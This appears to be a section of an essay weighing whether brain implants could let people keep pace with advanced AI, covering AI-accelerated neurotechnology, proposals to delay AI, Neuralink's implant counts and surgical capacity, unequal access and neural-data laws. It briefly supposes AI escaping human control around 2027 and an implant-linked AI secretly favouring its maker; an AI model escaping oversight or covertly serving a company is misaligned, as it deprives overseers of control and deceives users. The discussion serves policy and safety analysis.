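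Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they promised in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. That record doesn't prove the forecasts of 2027 right, but even if they are several years too early, the AI would still arrive before the implants in the fast column of the implant timetable.

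### Could AI speed up the implants?

The best reply is that AI will accelerate neurotechnology too. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how AI below human level might speed up science enough for people to enhance themselves before AGI. AI could plausibly write better decoders, search for tougher materials, simulate how a thread moves with the brain, and analyse a trial's data the day it ends.

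Cotra reasons that doubling the pace of AI progress requires researchers' work to go about ten times faster, because progress also needs computing power for experiments and good ideas get harder to find. In her simple model, researchers' labour and experiments matter equally, so progress depends on the square root of labour. If neurotechnology followed the same rule, ten times the labour with no extra experiments would make progress only about √10, or 3.2, times as fast. Neurotechnology experiments are also harder to scale up than computer runs, because many require operating on a patient.

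Some of the time can't shrink at all. If a path takes T₀ years, w of which are spent waiting to see what happens in people, and AI makes everything else s times faster, the total becomes

T = w + (T₀ − w) / s.

If a 15-year development path includes two years of waiting for results in patients and three in healthy volunteers, speeding up the other ten years by 3.2 times would shorten the total to about eight years. A tenfold speedup would shorten it to six, and infinitely fast research would still leave the five years of waiting.

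This limit affects evidence about durability most. Engineers can age materials quickly by heating them in salt water. By a common rule of thumb, the rate of wear doubles with every 10°C increase, so a casing kept at 67°C instead of body temperature would go through ten years' wear in about 15 months. This is a good way to find leaking seals, but it doesn't test for scar tissue or dying neurons, because nobody can speed up those processes by heating a brain.

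AI might instead find an early sign that predicts how long an implant will last. Researchers would need to check the sign against implants whose outcomes they already know. They could start with the Utah arrays that people have had for up to ten years, but a sign that works for their rigid needles might not work for flexible threads. Impedance once looked like such a sign but proved unreliable.

The reply also has a problem of order, because an AI that could design an enhancement implant and work out how to connect it to a person's reasoning would already be very capable, and the implant was meant to help people keep up with AI like that. *Biological superintelligence* relies on a slow, smooth rise to AGI, which would leave years when AI was good enough to transform neuroscience but not yet beyond human control. If the 2027 forecasts are right, that period is almost over. A commenter on *Biological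 superintelligence* doubts that useful brain extensions will come before AGI.

If the short forecasts are right, durability matters less for volunteers who only want to help steer AI through the next few years, but they would need a useful device almost immediately.

### Slowing AI until people can be enhanced

A more radical answer is to delay AI. The forum post *We have to Upgrade*, which dates from April 2023 or earlier, argues that AGI looks inevitable, that people as they are now would lose control soon afterwards, and that alignment with a much smarter, evolving system would probably not stay stable. It adds that even if people could control AI, some would use it to do terrible things. The post concludes that people themselves have to become superintelligent and wiser, and should aim to stay in control long enough to do so.

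The post estimates that people will be able to upgrade in about 15 years but will remain in control for only about six, a gap of about nine years. The six years consist of three or four until AGI and two or three after it. The post gives the 15-year estimate very wide error bars, but its argument doesn't depend on implants being ready in time if AI development continues at full speed.

The strongest case for delay also solves the problem of whether implants or advanced AI should come first. Developers could slow AI without giving it up by stopping at systems that were good at science but still controllable. Those systems could work on neurotechnology for years while clinical trials took as long as human testing requires. Researchers could follow volunteers properly and abandon bad designs. Alignment research would get the same extra time, so the delay would be useful even if implants worked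 less well than hoped.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who came up with the butcher number, thinks it is a mistake to abandon slow projects because AGI may come soon. Projects started now could still be useful if AGI comes late, and a delay would make that more likely. He doubts that electrodes can connect to enough of the brain. He considers engineering the genes of future children feasible, though society doesn't want it. Those children would need around 20 years to grow up, so his preferred route requires a longer delay than implants might.

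The idea of limiting AI's capabilities now has support at OpenAI as well as on forums. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with developers required to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

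Their plan would let AI advance once good safeguards were in place, without waiting for human enhancement. But a limit set relative to human ability could in principle rise as people became more capable, and it would allow some time for a merger. Christiano's proposed pause would instead last until alignment and security are in much better shape.

### How long a delay, and what stands in the way

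By the rough timetable above, the first enhancement implants might reach the market between mid-2034 and late 2044. If AI would otherwise escape human control around the end of 2027, it would have to be delayed by about seven to 17 years for the implants to arrive first, or by about four to 14 years if it would otherwise escape at the end of 2030. These figures don't include the time needed to implant many people after approval.

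Readers of *We have to Upgrade* thought it too hopeful. One, who had left a neuroscience doctorate to work on AI safety, wanted to delay AI by about 20 years. This reader had come to think that substantial enhancement was 50 to 75 years away, partly because academic research rewards curing disease and hinders work meant to raise people's abilities above normal. The reader also thought that a given amount of effort would delay AI by more time than it would cut from enhancement research.

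Another reader thought the 15-year estimate had essentially no chance of being right. The reader argued that even a method that already made chimpanzees much cleverer would need about 15 years of adaptation, ethical review and testing before people could use it, and no such method exists. The reader thought it might take 30 years with radical breakthroughs, but that those breakthroughs would mostly come from a superintelligence that had already arrived and spared humanity.

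Keeping the agreement would be at least as hard as setting its length. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a developer who secretly continued for six months would have models with time horizons about three times as long as everyone else's. Every serious developer in every country would have to resist the temptation to cheat for perhaps a decade, while cheaper computing made cheating easier. A reader of the post also feared that public warnings could backfire by convincing governments that whoever builds AGI first will control the world.

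The limit also has to be measurable. OpenAI's leaders suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate but objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Under a perplexity limit, companies might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which improves a model through trial and error in ways that perplexity would not capture well.

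One reader of *We have to Upgrade* expected brain enhancements to keep people level with AGI for no more than a few weeks or months. On this view, enhancement is worth having only if it leads to better decisions at the start, such as aligning the first AGI correctly. This aim is much more modest than lasting parity, and a small group of enhanced researchers might achieve it. But a delay long enough to enhance them would also give ordinary researchers seven to 17 more years to work on the same problem.

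The same reader saw one way brain devices could help a delay hold. If the devices could reliably detect lying, American and Chinese leaders could use them to prove they meant to keep a treaty on AGI. No device can do this, and one that did would have to work on people with strong reasons to cheat. But it would only need to read brain activity, and only in the few people whose word the treaty depended on.

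## How many people could be implanted, and who would gain power

The fourth premise behind merging also requires that enough people get implants. Neuralink had one participant in January 2024, 12 in September 2025, 21 in January 2026 and more than 30 in November 2026. That is fast growth for experimental brain surgery, but Musk and his company had aimed for many more.

### Neuralink's targets and results

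In 2019 Neuralink said that human trials could begin in 2020. *Elon Musk's Brain Implant Startup Is Ready to Start Surgery* (Vance, 2023) reports that Musk told his staff in July 2022 that he wanted implants in dozens of people the next year. By the end of 2023 Neuralink had not implanted a device in anyone.

Vance also describes investor documents with a target for each year. Teslarati and Fortune (2025) reported other targets that Musk set in public. The results below combine the company's announcements with the yearly counts in *Neuralink statistics*, a fan-run page on ElonX.

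| Target | Set by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 11 operations in 2024, 27 in 2025, 79 in 2026 | Investor documents, 2023 | 3, then 16 to 18, then roughly 10 to 20 by November |
| "High single digits" by the end of 2024 | Musk, July 2024 | 3 |
| More than 1,000 people in 2026 | Musk, July 2024 | More than 30 by November |
| 20 to 30 operations in 2025 | Musk, January 2025 | 16 to 18 |

On December 31, 2025, Musk wrote that Neuralink would start "high-volume production" in 2026 and move to an "almost entirely automated surgical procedure", according to Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production'*. Carolina Aguilar, who runs Neuralink's rival Inbrain, told The Debrief that she took "high-volume" to mean hundreds of implants a year, rising to the low thousands.

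Neuralink's clearest achievement since then is an operation in Toronto in which the robot pushed the threads through an intact dura. In Wexler's *Neuralink tests brain implant approach that leaves protective layer intact*, the company says this removes one of the most delicate manual steps and opens "a real path to scaling". But a neurosurgeon still led the operation, and the number of participants has not grown any faster. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Neuralink added just under two people a month. Even if "more than 30" participants meant 39, the company added people no faster over the next ten months. The factory may be making far more implants than this, but for now Neuralink can only put them in people who have joined a trial.

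Neuralink's latest known plan comes from investor documents that Bloomberg saw in 2025. *Neuralink targets $1 billion revenue by 2031, Bloomberg News reports* (Reuters, 2025) gives the goal as 20,000 operations a year by 2031, with five large clinics. It also gives an interim target of 2,000 a year by 2029, and *Elon Musk’s Neuralink projects $1 billion annual revenue by 2031* (Akintaro, 2025) gives one of 10,000 a year by 2030.

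### Surgeons, robots and clinics

Deep brain stimulation shows how slowly brain surgery has spread. Surgeons had placed more than 244,000 deep brain stimulation devices worldwide by August 2022, according to *Proceedings of the 10th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, and at least 300,000 by September 2025, according to *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*. That is an increase of about 18,000 devices a year, 38 years after the modern treatment began. One person can have more than one device. Neuralink's plan for 2031 would have it exceed that worldwide rate on its own.

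More people have received cochlear implants, which don't enter the brain. The total reached about a million in 2021 or 2022, some 60 years after the first implant, according to *Equitable access to cochlear implants*.

If Neuralink's five clinics shared 20,000 operations a year equally, each would do 4,000, or 16 every working day. *Directional electrodes in deep brain stimulation* surveyed mostly European university hospitals. Only 6% did more than 100 new deep brain stimulation operations a year, and the most common answer was 15 to 30.

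A clinic that only did implants could treat patients much faster than a hospital. Before the first human operation, Neuralink expected preparing the patient and opening the skull to take a couple of hours, and the robot's part to take about 25 minutes. At two and a half hours each, 20,000 operations would take 50,000 hours. If each surgeon can operate for 1,000 hours a year, 50 surgeons could do them all in a year. Live in the Future's *Neuralink Just Deleted Brain Surgery's Most Delicate Step* gives a much higher estimate, 333 surgeons for 10,000 operations, because it assumes each surgeon would fit in only 30 a year around their usual patients.

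According to that article, the United States has about 3,800 neurosurgeons and starts training 240 more each year. That is enough for Neuralink's plan if the company can hire specialists, but a million operations a year would occupy about 2,500 surgeons, two thirds of the American total.

Robots are less of a constraint. In 2022 Neuralink's dozen or so robots did 294 operations on animals, several times as many as the company has done on people in nearly three years. Live in the Future estimates that one robot could do 750 to 1,000 human operations a year, so 20,000 a year would need fewer than 30 robots. But a faster robot would save little time if its part of the operation takes only 25 minutes. To save surgeons' time, Neuralink would also have to automate opening and closing the head, and a regulator would have to allow it.

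If a million people had the same implant, a single hidden defect could also affect all of them, far more people than in a small trial. Florian Solzbacher of Blackrock Neurotech told The Debrief that making tens of thousands of devices would require carefully validated processes, and recalled that the FDA had once stopped a large company from selling pacemakers because of problems with their leads.

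More implants would also mean more complications. In January 2026 Neuralink reported no serious device-related adverse events in its 21 participants (Santhosh, 2026, *Elon Musk's Neuralink says it has 21 participants enrolled in trials*), but with so few people, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. Even a 1% rate of permanent harm would mean 200 people harmed a year at the 2031 target.

### Aftercare, money and willingness

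Every person with an implant also needs aftercare. Cochlear implant users need it for life, with frequent visits in the first year and one every six or twelve months after that, according to *Patient preferences for Remote cochlear implant management*. On that schedule, a million brain implant users would need one to two million appointments a year after their first year.

Neuralink estimated in 2023 that an operation would cost it about $10,500, including exams, parts and labour, and that it would charge insurers about $40,000. The 2025 plan implies a price of $50,000 ($1 billion in revenue from 20,000 operations). This is similar to the $40,000 to $60,000 that an uninsured American pays for a cochlear implant. Since insurers are unlikely to cover an enhancement, healthy buyers would probably have to pay for the first operation and each replacement themselves.

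In a Pew Research Center survey of 10,260 American adults in November 2021, 78% did not want a brain chip to process information faster and more accurately, and 20% did. Widespread use of such chips would be a bad idea for society according to 56%, and a good one according to 13%. Still, 20% of American adults is about 50 million people, far more than surgeons could operate on in decades. Lack of interest would therefore probably not slow the spread of implants at first, but it would limit how many people eventually got them.

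Saying yes in a survey is much easier than having surgery. *Trends in Adult Cochlear Implant Access and Uptake* (D'Haese, Van de Heyning and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in 2019 no more than 20% of profoundly deaf people in most rich countries had a cochlear implant, and only 2.5% worldwide. These figures are rough, and the lead author works for an implant maker. About 75% of people with the most severe hearing loss use hearing aids, which need no operation. Funding and clinic capacity explain part of the low uptake of implants, but some places with few implants have no waiting list. Worries about surgery put people off, and many never hear about implants or get a referral. An unproven enhancement can't count on reaching most healthy people when a proven treatment for deafness reaches so few of those it could help.

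### From 30 people to a million

Suppose 30 people have Neuralink implants in late 2026 and the number doubles every year. It would reach about a million (983,040) after 15 years, in late 2041. One of Neuralink's founders has said the long-term goal is to make the implant available to billions. Reaching the first billion would take another ten years of doubling.

Replacing implants affects the numbers only after a delay. The table assumes that each implant lasts exactly eight years, that growth stops at year 15, and that nobody dies or gives up the implant.

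| Year | Users | First implants that year | Replacements that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 960 | 480 | 0 |
| 10 | 30,720 | 15,360 | 60 |
| 15 | 983,040 | 491,520 | 1,920 |
| 20 | 983,040 | 0 | 61,680 |
| 23 | 983,040 | 0 | 493,440 |

During the boom, replacements are a tiny share of operations because hardly anyone had an implant eight years earlier. A company could grow for 15 years and barely notice the problem. Then, in year 23, half of all users would need brain surgery. If replacements were spread evenly over time, keeping the number of users constant would take about 123,000 operations a year, nearly seven times the current worldwide rate for deep brain stimulation. A billion users would need 125 million operations a year.

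Yearly doubling is a generous assumption. Neuralink's total grew sevenfold in 2025 but less than doubled in the first ten months of 2026. To keep up yearly doubling, surgeons would have to give almost half a million people their first implant in year 15.

### Whether implants could spread like phones

Supporters can reply that phones and laser eye surgery also began with a few users. Early mobile phones were heavy and expensive, and rich buyers helped to pay for the improvements that made them cheap. Live in the Future reports that LASIK, the common form of laser eye surgery, grew in the United States from about 100,000 operations a year to a peak of about 1.5 million, while the price per eye fell from about $5,000 to between $1,000 and $2,000. It gives much of the credit to a laser that replaced the surgeon's blade for the hardest cut, and expresses the hope that Neuralink's robot will do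 the same for brain implants. That overstates the laser's role, because LASIK was already spreading quickly when surgeons still made the cut with a blade.

The reply does show that a procedure can start small and still become common, and that a specialised clinic can make an operation routine. If Neuralink's operation became as quick and safe as LASIK, the surgical limits above would mostly disappear.

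Unlike a phone, a brain implant requires surgery and can't simply be put away if the user dislikes it. LASIK is surgery too, but on the surface of the eye, where mistakes are rarely life-threatening. A thread pushed into a blood vessel in the brain could cause a stroke. LASIK also leaves no device behind, so the patient doesn't depend on a company for repairs and software. Phones and LASIK both offered healthy people something they plainly wanted and could not get more easily another way, which no brain implant has yet done.

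### Copies against operations

The power argument depends on how many people have implants, and AI has a large advantage in numbers. Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its computers can handle, and it can replace them all at once with an improved version.

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. If an hour of an agent's work counts as an hour of a person's, that is about 440 years of full-time work for one person. Neuralink would need six months to implant 10,000 people at the rate it is targeting for 2031, and more than 400 years at two implants a month.

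The AI half of a merged person can be copied, so each user might direct thousands of agents, and a supporter could argue that this makes the comparison unfair. But someone with a keyboard can also direct thousands of agents. Surgery adds a better connection to one human mind, which still can't be copied.

Suppose that each of 10,000 AI agents needs one minute of human judgement a day. That is about 167 hours of work, enough for 21 people on eight-hour shifts. If an implant made everyone twice as fast, 11 people could do it. A company could get the same amount of supervision by hiring ten more people instead of operating on 11. Hiring more people helps only when the shortage is of human time. If the decisions are too hard for any ordinary person, more people won't help, and an implant that improved judgement would be worth much more.

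### Who would be first

Patients are first in line for implants for now, and they have the best claim to them. But Neuralink hoped in 2025 to put its device in a healthy person by 2030, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Neuralink Plans Speech Trial, Nonmedical Brain Implant* (2025). At $50,000 per implant, the first healthy users would probably be wealthy people, employees of the companies involved, and people whose employer or government paid.

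The history of cochlear implants suggests that the gap could last. Doctors agree that the implants are useful, but six decades after the first one, access is still unequal. Around 80% of people with hearing loss live in low- and middle-income countries, where there is often no public money for implants and patients rely on charity or their own savings. *Equitable access to cochlear implants* describes families travelling to countries such as India for an operation they can afford.

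The power argument depends on implants that enhance people enough to keep a superior AI in check. If only a small group had such implants at first, that group could also dominate everyone else, which is the danger in Musk's joke about Superman. Unequal early access would matter little if implants only let people move a cursor slightly faster than their colleagues.

This danger would be smaller if the group worked for a public body that chose its members, limited their terms and published their decisions. It would also be smaller if the enhancement helped only with a narrow task, such as inspecting the internals of an AI, and was no use for winning elections or making money. Either arrangement would require laws and institutions strong enough to control people cleverer than the officials in charge, which is a smaller version of the problem of controlling AI.

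### Who controls the software

Even if billions of people had implants, power might not be widely shared. Musk imagines many human-AI pairs checking one another, but this requires the pairs to be independent. If they all ran the same model from one company, a change to that model could shift all their advice in the same direction at once.

Neuralink repaired Noland Arbaugh's cursor control with software, which helped him greatly and shows how much a company can change after surgery. But whoever can improve an implant remotely can also restrict it, charge for it or switch it off. A user who objects can't easily move to a competitor, because switching could require another brain operation. Neuralink and Merge Labs both have ties to AI developers, so the companies that make the implants might also choose the AI that runs on them.

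Governments are a more serious worry. Jack, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued in 2020 that brain-computer interfaces could help make a dictatorship permanent. Dictators have always had to guess who is loyal, but a regime that could read people's brains might find opponents before they acted. If it could also alter their brain activity, it might remove their wish to resist. Revolts and palace coups, which have ended many dictatorships, would become much harder.

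No device available today comes close to reading or instilling loyalty. Speech implants decode words that cooperative people attempt to say. The limits on surgery would also protect most citizens, since a regime could hardly operate on 50 million unwilling people. But a dictator's survival depends mainly on a few thousand generals, guards and officials, and a regime could implant them quickly even at the 2,000 operations a year that Neuralink is targeting for 2029. Enforcing loyalty this way would therefore need far fewer implants than the widely shared power that Musk hopes for. If headsets could do the same thing, factories could make enough for the rest of the population.

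### Laws on neural data

Lawmakers have addressed privacy first. Colorado and California added neural data to their consumer privacy laws in 2024. Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025, and Connecticut's rules took effect in July 2026. These laws treat recordings of the nervous system as sensitive information, like genetic or health data, and give people some say over how companies collect and use them. U.S. senators proposed the MIND Act in September 2025. According to The Debrief, it would have the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, examine how companies should handle such data.

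These are useful protections for people with implants against companies that want to sell their brain recordings or train an AI on them without asking. They do much less to limit the power others could gain through implants. The state laws are aimed mainly at businesses, so they offer little defence against a government that wants to read its citizens' brains. They rely heavily on consent, which protects people less if they feel they need an implant to keep their jobs. They also deal with information taken from the brain, although the greater danger in a two-way merger is the information sent into it.

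The FDA oversees brain implants in the United States and can halt sales of a dangerous one. It judges whether a device is safe and does what the maker promises. An implant could pass that test and still connect its user to an AI that secretly favours the company that built it.
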